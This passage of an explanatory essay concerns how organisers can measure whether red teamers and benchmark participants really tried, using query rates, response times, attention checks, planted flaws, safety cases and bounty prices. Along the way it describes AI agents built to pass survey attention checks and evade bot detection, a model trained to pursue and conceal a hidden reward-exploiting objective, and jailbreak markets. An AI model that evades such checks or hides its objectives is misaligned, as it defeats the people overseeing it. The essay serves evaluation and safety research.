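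More hours don't reliably produce more findings, either. Anthropic estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours red teaming its week-long public demo in February 2025, an average of 11 hours each. One participant found a universal jailbreak near the end of the week. The private programme had found none, despite more total hours and more than twice as many per person. The demo's participants may have had an easier job, because it covered only chemical weapons and graded answers automatically and immediately.

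The demo's figure of 339 people also isn't comparable with the 183 active users. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who tried and failed it, however long they worked.

### Findings per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues compared their four systems by serious breaks per thousand queries because the number of breaks, and the time testers took to find them, depend more on how much testing each system received. They included queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who might be using the programme for other purposes. This stricter rule works much better than a minimum of three blocks, mainly because the newer classifiers refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, so someone doing homework would almost never reach 5%.

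The filter still measures what people asked about, not how hard they tried. A tester who pastes in the same blocked prompt all afternoon has a 100% refusal rate and passes. A skilled attacker who has learned to avoid the classifiers might have 40 refusals in 1,000 queries, or 4%, and the filter would remove all 1,000 from the count.

Dividing breaks by queries corrects for the amount of testing as long as the queries are of similar quality. If the same people send twice as many queries of the same kind, they should find about twice as many breaks, and the rate stays the same. But the calculation gives a thousand lazy queries the same weight as a thousand careful ones.

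For example, suppose two systems are equally strong, and careful testers send each of them 100,000 queries and find two serious breaks in each. Both have a rate of 0.02 breaks per thousand queries. Other participants then send the second system 300,000 slight variations on prompts it has already blocked, and find nothing. Its rate falls to 0.005, so it looks four times as strong as the first. The 5% filter doesn't help, because the classifiers refuse most of the variations. This error benefits the developer, so it's less likely that anyone will look for it.

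The published totals give a rough idea of how fast people worked. For the newest system, Cunningham and colleagues report 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. They estimated the hours by counting five-minute buckets with any activity, which contained between nine and ten queries on average. Few people can repeatedly read an answer, think about it and write a new attack in half a minute, so scripts or quick variations probably account for many of the queries, though a few busy accounts could have sent most of them. The true hours could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out long pauses to think.

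### Answers too fast to have been read

Educational researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because students often take tests that don't affect their grades. In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort. The researcher sets a minimum time for each question, below which nobody could have read it and worked out an answer. Any faster answer counts as a rapid guess. For a test with k questions:

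response-time effort = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Here s is 1 for a question if the person took at least the minimum time, and 0 if they were faster. A five-question test might go like this:

| Question | Minimum time | Time taken | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 21 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 |
| 3 (long passage) | 12 seconds | 48 seconds | 1 |
| 4 (long passage) | 12 seconds | 7 seconds | 0 |
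| 5 | 4 seconds | 9 seconds | 1 |

The person made a plausible attempt at three questions out of five, so their response-time effort is 0.6. This resembles the effort fraction but usually overestimates it, because someone who looks at their phone for a minute and then guesses gets full credit.

*To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores?* (Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt, 2022) combined 25 studies of low-stakes tests with more than 443,000 test takers. On average, 28% of test takers made at least one rapid guess, and about 7% of all answers were rapid guesses. These guesses lowered a group's average score by 0.13 standard deviations.

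*Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment* (Wise and DeMars, 2005), an older review of research on motivation, found that students performed substantially worse when they weren't motivated. According to Rios and colleagues, the review covered 12 studies, and people taking a test with high stakes scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than people taking the same test with low stakes. That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, while 0.13 standard deviations would move them only to the 55th.

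Rios and colleagues complain that others often misquote 0.59 as the effect of low effort. That figure comes from comparing groups that faced different stakes and may have differed in other ways. The 0.13 figure covers only guesses fast enough to detect. Someone who reads each question once and picks the first plausible answer lowers the average without making any rapid guesses. The full effect of low effort could therefore lie between the two figures.

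The difference can determine whether a model beats a human baseline. If people's scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, low effort might lower their scores by about 2 points on the smaller figure or 9 on the larger one. A model that leads unmotivated participants by 5 points would still be ahead after the smaller correction but not the larger.

Removing test-takers who guess can leave an unusually able group, just as removing casual entrants from a leaderboard can. Researchers can instead drop only the rapid answers and keep the rest of each person's test. This preserves more data but still biases the results if guessing is related to ability.

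Response times are most useful for baseline participants who answer multiple-choice questions. *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* (Wise and Gao, 2017) notes that the original measure was meant for questions with set answers that people must complete before moving on, and outlines a more general method for other kinds. Response times are much less suitable for red teaming because it has no natural minimum time. A tester can prepare ten prompts in advance and send them within a minute, or see at a glance that the model has refused and try again.

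### Asking people how hard they tried

Participants can report effort that logs don't record. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent 45 minutes trying to get a language model to produce harmful stereotypes, then completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated their effort at 8.4 on average, higher than any other part of their workload, including mental demand at 7.0.

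The participants made only about four attempts each, although an attempt averaged nearly seven exchanges with the model. Judged by the number of attempts alone, they would look idle next to contestants who make hundreds, but most of their attempts succeeded and they said the work was hard. They may have exaggerated, since few people tell a researcher that they didn't try. High ratings can also reflect how difficult the task was, as well as how hard someone tried.

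Silm and colleagues (2020), cited by Rios and colleagues, found that achievement had a correlation of 0.72 with response-time effort but only 0.33 with self-reported effort. This suggests that timing is the better measure of effort, but the gap overstates its advantage. A rapid guess is usually wrong, so it lowers the score directly, and students who don't know the material have more reason to guess.

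People seem to be better at recording time than at judging it afterwards. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up, but the times they noted after each task showed a slowdown close to the one in their screen recordings. In its survey, Anthropic asked about all the hours since the programme began, which is closer to the kind of judgement the developers got wrong. A short note after every session would probably have given Anthropic better data to fit.

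### Recordings and variety

Screen recordings contain much of what a query log leaves out, such as reading, searching and drafting in another window. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, but this covered only 29% of the hours in their trial with 16 developers. Labelling thousands of hours from a bounty would be very expensive, though an organiser could label a random sample. Some testers would also refuse to be recorded, especially those who want to keep their methods private.

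Measuring how varied the attempts are takes fewer resources. The practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) treat coverage and diversity as main criteria alongside the success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an automated attacker has reached and scores how much its findings differ from known attacks. Such measures are meant to distinguish a method that produces useful evidence from one that only produces many prompts.

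*PersonaTeaming* (2025), another study of automated attacks, calculates a diversity score as 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how much of each prompt's wording also appears in the other prompts. Applied to people, the score would be close to 0 for the crowdworkers who repeatedly sent the same sentence with a few words changed, even if they sent hundreds of versions. It would be high for someone who completely reworded a single idea each time, so researchers often compare the meaning of prompts as well as their wording.

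Diversity scores can misrepresent how hard an individual tester worked, though. A tester who spends 30 hours refining one promising attack may work harder than anyone else in the programme and still have the lowest diversity score. Someone who tries one obvious prompt in each category gets a perfect coverage score within a few minutes. The scores are more useful for a whole team, because a team that sends many similar queries has tested far less than you would expect from its query count.

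### A model that watches for low effort

An organiser can also check for low effort while people are still working. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes such a check in HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people chatted with two anonymous models at once and said which they preferred. Participants chose their own topics and earned £9 an hour. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, checked their messages as they arrived for one-word replies, repeated or pasted text, unrelated jumps between topics and attempts to game the system.

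Anyone the monitor flagged received immediate advice on how to do better, and the researchers removed people after three warnings. They removed less than 1.6% of the sample, or at most about 370 people. This rate could mean that nearly everyone was engaged, that the warnings worked, or that the monitor missed people who wrote full sentences without caring about the comparison. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in their being diligent.

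Live monitoring can catch low effort in time to correct it, while analysing logs afterwards only lets the organiser discount the wasted time. But the HUMAINE rules would suit red teaming badly, because repeated text and sudden changes of topic can be deliberate attacks, and the organiser is paying participants to try to game the system. A monitor for red teamers would have to judge whether each attempt makes sense given what happened before, which is much harder than spotting a one-word reply.

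### Work that leaves no trace, and traces without work

All these measures record activity, but some of the most valuable red teaming work doesn't produce any. A tester might think about a problem on the train, read papers for an evening and then send three queries that break the system. A log that counts time in five-minute buckets would record at most 15 minutes. Sharma and colleagues report that some participants used other language models to help develop their attacks. Anthropic's logs would not include that work unless those models were also Anthropic's.

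Testers can more easily produce the opposite error on purpose. If an organiser paid for logged hours, a tester could run a script that sends one query every four minutes. Every five-minute bucket would then contain at least one query, so the tester would earn credit for 24 hours a day. That takes 360 queries a day, which is far too slow a rate to look automated. A chatbot could word each query differently to keep the diversity score high, and include enough forbidden topics to pass the 5% filter.

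Response times have worked well in education partly because test takers don't know that anyone is measuring them, as Rios and colleagues point out. Students who knew the minimum time could wait a few seconds before guessing. An organiser could likewise keep its measure of effort secret from testers, but outsiders need to know the method to trust the result. Publishing it after the programme ends solves this only once, because the next group of testers can read it before they start.

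## Can hidden checks show whether people are trying?

Testers who know how an organiser measures their time or activity can often fake those measures. Hidden checks solve part of this problem. The organiser adds items to the work that it already knows the answers to, and sees whether the tester finds the answers. It can tell everyone that such items exist, and even publish the old ones, as long as it writes new ones for the next study.

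### Attention checks

The simplest hidden check is an attention check, a question with a known answer that catches participants who are not reading. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, researchers showed 509 people two short lines of text and asked them to type only the highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters. The researchers excluded the 69 people (14%) who typed something else or nothing.

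Failing a hidden check is fairly strong evidence that someone wasn't reading, but passing is weak evidence that they were. Suppose a participant reads 70% of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest. They will pass any one check 78% of the time and three in a row 47% of the time. Even someone who reads every question may not be trying, because they can read a hard mathematics problem properly and then guess.

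Some researchers now screen much more strictly. For Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, 344 people on Prolific decided whether to give tasks to a human or an AI worker. The researchers kept 200 and rejected 107 for failing quality control. (The other 37 had tried to take part more than once or were surplus.) They excluded anyone who did any of the following:

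- ticked a hidden checkbox meant to expose AI agents
- failed a comprehension quiz three or more times
- spent a minute or more outside the study's window
- left the window five or more times
- barely moved the mouse between clicks

Collins and colleagues recruited 905 people for a second study and rejected 275 by the same rules, so about 30% failed both times. They set the rules before collecting the data and made them strict to guard against bots. They don't report how many people broke each rule. The rules would exclude someone who spent a minute answering an email in another tab, and they could also miss someone who stared at the screen and clicked at random.

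At the other extreme, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, removed only 4 of 424 people (1%) from a human baseline. They used three simple attention checks and recruited from a pool that Prolific had already selected for AI work. The gap between 1% and 31% is probably due more to the exclusion rules and recruitment than to how hard people worked. Saying that all participants "passed attention checks" therefore means little unless the report describes the checks.

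### AI agents that pass

Researchers designed these checks to catch careless people and simple bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and starts each survey with an invented age, income, education and home state. It remembers its earlier answers, pauses as if reading, and types one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

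Westwood gave the AI agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also did well on questions meant to expose AI by asking for something few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests, as an ordinary person would.

Agents don't need a large model to pass attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three small models that run on a single computer. All three passed the attention checks on both question pages in every completed run. The survey's code made this easier by labelling the questions and options in a form that a program can read directly.

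So a passed attention check no longer shows that a person was there. How much this matters depends on how many participants are agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 possible tests for AI on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. This showed which tests real people fail. They kept five that people rarely failed and agents often did, including one based on typing patterns and one that used instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read and a person can't see. They then ran the survey on seven platforms:

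| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person could be due to chance. Prolific supplied the participants for many AI evaluations, including *ChatBench* and Liu and colleagues' persuasion experiment, so this result is fairly reassuring for those evaluations. The result for Mechanical Turk is alarming, but the platform has announced that it stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

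The five tests caught every run by six agents whose designers had tried to avoid detection without seeing the survey. Zhang and colleagues never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. They doubt that anyone would use it for money, because it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost is less of a deterrent in AI evaluations, many of which pay more. Jones and Bergen paid $13.75 for a session of their Turing test, so an agent could make a profit there even if it cost twice as much to run.

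Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Both results can be right, because Westwood tested what an agent can do and the Prolific study counted how often people seem to use one. An organiser who recruits from a well-run platform probably gets few agents among the participants today, but has to keep checking.

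### People who hand their work to AI

A more ordinary problem is that some real participants paste the question into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use in a mid-2025 survey about drones. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and asked them whether they had used AI. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific used AI in the basic version of the survey, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. When the researchers asked another group of 50 on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of AI use. That is encouraging, but 8% of 50 is only four people, so the difference could be luck.

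Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the estimated share of participants using AI, though it was still at least 27.5%. However, 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The people who had relied on AI apparently didn't start trying once it was harder to use.

Estimates of AI use from other studies vary with the method. Xu and Malkin cite one study that estimated 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI on a text-summarising task, and another in which 34% of participants in an online survey admitted using it. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of people copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. The share who used AI was probably lower, since people also copy text to look up a word or move their own writing.

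Reading the answers doesn't reliably reveal AI use either. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily recognised text from simple AI use, but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent.

Old-fashioned checks still catch some suspected AI users. Only 67% of the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots answer it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

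Secret AI use can distort a human baseline in the opposite direction from laziness. As in an uplift trial, it makes the two sides of the comparison more alike, so the model's lead over people looks too small.

Some organisers avoid the problem by permitting AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues let participants use it as long as they didn't rely on it exclusively. Individual participants got only 43.5% of the answers right, while GPT-5 mini alone got 68.9%, so most of them evidently weren't just passing on a good model's answers. But because they were allowed to use AI, their score doesn't measure what people can do without it.

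Red teamers' secret use of AI matters mostly when a campaign finds nothing. The organiser may then think it has tested its safeguards against 100 people's ideas, when most of those ideas came from one chatbot.

### Scores too low to be accidental

Participants can also do badly on purpose. For example, a baseline participant who owns shares in an AI company might want the model to win. Neuropsychologists have a test for a similar problem, patients who exaggerate memory loss to get compensation.

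In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient sees 50 drawings. The examiner then shows 50 pairs, each with one drawing from the set and one new one, and asks which drawing the patient saw before. A patient who remembers nothing can only guess, and will get about 25 right. The chance of guessing 18 or fewer correctly is:

P(18 or fewer) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,18)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 50 questions right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.3%. A score that low suggests the patient recognised the right drawings and avoided them, since nobody can reliably avoid the right answer without knowing which one it is.

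Someone who guesses every answer gets about 25, and someone who tries on only half the questions, gets those right and guesses the rest gets about 37. Low effort pulls the score down towards 25, but only deliberately avoiding correct answers reliably pushes it below that. A very low score is therefore unusually good evidence of faking, though people who score in the ordinary range may not be trying either.

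A careful faker can also avoid detection. Someone who knows all 50 answers and deliberately gets 20 wrong will score 30, which looks like poor memory. Examiners therefore use a second cutoff and treat scores below 45 as suspicious, because most people with real memory problems do better than that. This catches more people, including lazy ones, but it relies on knowing that the task is easy for almost everybody, which isn't true of hard benchmark questions.

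The method needs a stricter threshold in a large study. If 500 people guessed every answer, about 16 would score 18 or lower by luck. The method doesn't work for red teaming, because searching for jailbreaks has no chance-level score to compare a tester's result with.

### Planted flaws

The closest equivalent of an attention check in red teaming is a planted flaw, a weakness that the organiser inserts to see whether the testers find it. Software engineers have used the idea since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills proposed it as a way to estimate how many errors remain in a program.

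Suppose an organiser plants 10 flaws, and the testers find 4 of them along with 6 real ones. They found 40% of the planted flaws. If they also found 40% of the real ones, then 6 is 40% of the total, and there are about 15:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found) = 6 × 10/4 = 15

About nine real flaws would then remain. This estimate is rough because there are so few planted flaws. If testers find 4 out of 10, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 8 and 49.

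A larger problem is the assumption that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find:

| Situation | Planted flaws found | Real flaws found | Estimated real flaws | Actual real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to find | 4 of 10 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Planted flaws are easier | 8 of 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Someone tells the testers about the planted flaws | 10 of 10 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Planted flaws are harder | 2 of 10 | 6 | 30 | 15 |

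Planted flaws that are too easy to find and flaws that leak to testers both make the system look safer than it is. These are also the more likely mistakes. An obvious weakness is much easier to invent than one as obscure as an undiscovered jailbreak, and a developer who wants a good result has no reason to work hard on the obscure kind. Leaks can come from the staff who planted the flaws or from testers sharing what they find.

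An organiser could make the planted flaws more realistic by restoring real ones it has already fixed. For example, an AI company might use a test copy to restore a gap in its safeguards that took an earlier tester 30 hours to find. These flaws would still be easier to find than average, because somebody did find them. The organiser would also need testers who hadn't heard about them.

The formula doesn't help when testers find no real flaws, because its estimate is then zero whether they found one planted flaw or all ten. But the share of planted flaws they found still shows how likely they were to find a flaw of that kind. For example, a system might start out equally likely to be robust or to have one serious flaw. If the testers find 4 of the 10 planted flaws but no real ones, the chance that the system is robust rises from 50% to about 63%. If they find 9 planted flaws but no real ones,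 it rises to 91%.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports use planted flaws every day. A security officer may look at X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a bomb, so an alert officer and a bored one have the same record. Threat image projection software adds a false image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. The officer presses a button to report it, and the software reveals that the image was false and records the result.

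The false images can also make officers more likely to find real threats. In a visual search experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Red teamers facing a strong safeguard also rarely find anything, so planted flaws might keep them looking, though this experiment is only indirect evidence for that.

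A good score with false X-ray images shows only that an officer can find threats in X-ray images. It doesn't measure how well the officer does pat-downs. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an officer patted down a tester and missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back.

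### A hidden objective to find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a flaw in a language model's goals by training it to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

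Three teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The game was a good test of whether people with a given kind of access can uncover such an objective. But the fourth team's failure isn't good evidence that it tried less hard, since it had much less to work with.

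The result may not carry over to an ordinary audit. The teams knew they were in a contest and that there was something to find, which gave them a strong reason to keep looking. The researchers had also planted the objective by adding documents about reward models' errors to the training data, where the three successful teams could search for them. If a model had picked up an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

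### Skill, effort and the kind of flaw

Testers who find a planted flaw must have had enough skill and put in enough effort to find that kind of flaw with the access they had. If they miss it, the organiser can't tell whether they lacked skill or effort. Planting flaws of varying difficulty helps distinguish the two. A tester who misses a flaw that nearly any competent person would notice probably wasn't looking, while one who finds the easy flaws but misses the hard ones may have reached the limit of their skill.

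Even flaws that look easy to spot can mislead the organiser about effort. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, damaged the reasoning in solutions to school mathematics problems but left the final answers correct, and asked 195 people on Prolific to grade them. The participants had passed three validation questions and earned 10 cents for each correct grade. The researchers blocked copying and pasting and warned that they would reject anyone who used AI.

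People marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions, but they did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step. Readers probably fill in the missing step without noticing. An organiser who had planted only missing steps might have concluded that nobody was trying, even though the same people did much better on other kinds of flaw.

Sun and colleagues also included sound solutions, and people wrongly marked down 17% of them. The sound solutions matter because a participant could catch every planted flaw by marking every solution as flawed, without reading any. Red-teaming organisers need a similar safeguard, such as a penalty for false reports, against testers who report everything that looks odd.

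A planted flaw also provides evidence about effort only until someone finds it. A tester who finds one on the first morning may do nothing for the rest of the month. To learn about the later weeks, the organiser has to add new flaws during the test or plant some that take weeks to reach.

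## What would a stronger guarantee of effort take?

Pay, logs and hidden checks provide evidence that testers tried, but someone still has to argue from that evidence to a conclusion about safety. The fullest published attempt is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, an imaginary developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

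### From hours of red teaming to a risk estimate

The developer gives each red teamer a set of harmful requests and records how many they get the assistant to fulfil over time. This produces one time-to-success curve per person. The developer then combines and extends these curves to estimate E(r), the time an attacker would need to get r requests past the safeguards.

Specialists then estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. The model assumes that safeguards delay the attacker but change nothing else:

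p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after the time in brackets. Attackers give up at different points, so the developer averages p over how long they are likely to persist. The developer multiplies this average by the number of attempts a year and the harm from each success to get the yearly risk, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

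For example, suppose attackers need answers to 60 requests and make three a day, so they would need 20 days with an unguarded assistant. Of every 100 attackers, 50 would work that long and a tenth of those would succeed, which makes five successes. Red teamers need another 40 days to get the same answers past the safeguards. Only 5 attackers in 100 would persist for all 60 days, so at the same success rate the estimate falls to 0.5 successes per 100 attackers.

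If the red teamers' effort fraction was 0.25, however, their 40 days amounted to only 10 days of full effort. Equally skilled attackers working at full effort would finish in 30 days. If 30 in 100 would work that long, the true figure is three successes, which is six times the estimate.

The safety case therefore has to claim that the red team's members are more competent on average than the expected attackers, have at least comparable resources, and are "well-incentivized". The expected attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A red team that lacks skill, tools or motivation will take longer than it should to get past the safeguards, which makes them look stronger than they are.

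Skill can make up for some missing effort. An expert who works five times as fast as a novice could have an effort fraction e of 0.2 and still match a novice at full effort. The argument therefore works even if e is well below 1, provided that the developer knows how large the skill advantage is and the attackers don't include experts.

### Testing the rules for red teamers

Clymer and colleagues support the word "well-incentivized" with rules about hiring and pay. They don't propose measuring how hard the red teamers worked.

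The developer pays contractors a flat wage, plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. This combination is sensible because the wage keeps people working when success looks unlikely, and the bonus gives them a reason to look for it. But the paper's evidence is that the developer pays "large sums of money", and it gives no figures.

The bonus could also distort the curves. Because a faster break implies more risk, a contractor might develop an attack in their own time and start the clock only when it works. The safeguards would then look weaker than they are. That is safer than overestimating them, but it could prevent a release.

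Participants in the public bounty earn money only for fulfilled requests. This is the weakest of the rules, though the paper calls it a proper incentive. Testers who believe a system is unbreakable make little effort when they are paid only for success, so a developer with a strong reputation would also need to pay them something for searching.

To prevent boredom, the developer removes contractors who perform much worse than the others. This gives people a reason to avoid last place, but it only compares them with each other. If ten contractors all work at 30% effort, removing the worst two leaves eight still working at 30%. The contractors could even agree to put in little effort.

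Luck makes the ranking even less useful. If ten equally good contractors each spend 40 hours of full effort on a system that takes an average of 100 hours to break, about seven of them will find nothing. Removing those seven would punish bad luck and teach the rest to chase easy finds. On a very strong system, everyone scores zero and there is no ranking. Comparing contractors with a fixed standard, such as a set of planted flaws, would measure effort better than comparing them with each other.

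The developer also avoids contractors who own equity in the company or stand to gain substantially from the model's release. This removes an obvious reason to fail on purpose and is easy to check. But it doesn't give contractors a reason to work hard, and it doesn't exclude those who hope the developer will hire them again.

To keep the red team's effort useful, another rule bars the developer from training its safeguards on the team's queries, except through the same routine patching that it will use after release. Without this rule, the safeguards could become good at stopping these particular people while remaining easy for others to break.

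### How long experts take

Clymer and colleagues took many of these recommendations from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). The principles ask developers to do five things:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
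5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in letting outsiders criticise the final justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. Readers would then know what the testing was for and who did it, both of which affect the value of e.

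The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also gives the time its own experts needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. For the first system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on biological misuse requests. The second took over seven hours and required a new attack. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

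The institute's experts later took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

Since these are times to success, low effort by the experts could only have made the systems look stronger than they are.

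Comparing two such times is riskier. If both systems were equally strong and experts found jailbreaks at random at a constant average rate, there would still be about a 5% chance that one search took at least 40 times as long as the other. The improvement is probably real, because the second system also withstood the known attack that had defeated the first, but the factor of 40 is a very rough estimate.

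The institute also found large differences between developers and between types of request. An institute researcher says in *State of Jailbreaks* that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A figure for "expert hours" should therefore come with the name of the system, the type of request and a description of the expert.

### Security measured by price

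An organiser could also measure money instead of hours. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of finding a new flaw in it. The organiser offers a reward and raises it until someone reports a flaw. If nobody reports one at $20,000 and someone does at $40,000, the price is between the two.

The appeal of a rising reward is that nobody has to watch the testers. If people aren't trying because the reward is too small, the organiser raises it until the work is worth doing. Anyone who waits for a higher offer risks losing the reward to a rival, so competition should keep the reward close to the cost of finding the flaw.

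A reward that someone claims is good evidence, because it shows that this amount was enough. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. It might mean that finding a flaw costs more than the reward, but there are other explanations:

- Capable people haven't heard of the offer, or haven't had time to look.
- They overestimate the difficulty, so the reward looks too small for the work.
- They don't trust the organiser to pay.
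- They have found a flaw and have a better buyer.

Some buyers pay more than bounty programs do for ordinary software flaws. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for one type of attack on Android phones. Someone who found such an attack and cared only about money wouldn't report it for a $100,000 bounty.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can sell copies to many buyers. Ten buyers paying $5,000 each would bring in $50,000, more than a $35,000 bounty, and each buyer could be one of the safety case's novices with under $30,000. An unclaimed $35,000 bounty therefore doesn't show that an attacker would have to pay $35,000. Clymer and colleagues have their developer monitor black markets and buy jailbreaks whenever the price falls to a level a novice might pay. That would measure the attacker's price more directly, though a reliable buyer also encourages people to produce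 more jailbreaks for sale.

Two large offers from late 2026 show how far current practice is from Schechter's measure. In October, the testing firm Gray Swan launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, in which contestants attacked AI agents with prompt injections. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

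The $300,000 is a pool for many prizes, so it isn't the price of any one flaw. If 1,000 people took part, it would average $300 each. Two weeks is also a short time for an attack that needs long preparation, even if the pool is large.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, also told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red team the leading models, because the work takes more technical skill than it used to. The firm's online community remains at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without a lot of work to keep members engaged. If fewer capable people are looking, an unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than it was when the contests began in 2024. Gray Swan now offers beginners training and easier challenges, which may eventually help.

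In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for finding vulnerabilities in its software. Exceptional critical findings can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The usual limit for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses, so most finders can expect less than the headline figure. Because these rewards are for software flaws, they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

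When rewards rise over time, finders may hold back a report in the hope of a better offer. OpenAI addressed this by applying its new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topping up bounties from the previous 30 days. It also pays more for high-quality reports and gives larger bonuses to regular contributors. Both could encourage careful work, though only from people who find something.

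### Attackers from the company that guards the plant

Gray Swan, like most firms in its business, works for the companies whose models it tests. The US nuclear industry had a more extreme version of this arrangement. Plants there must defend against mock attacks in which a team with simulated weapons tries to reach vital equipment.

In 2003 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised these exercises because the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and used unrealistic weapons, and because plants put extra guards on duty for the test. The industry responded with a dedicated, properly trained attack force. But in 2004 its trade association chose Wackenhut to run the force, even though Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants.

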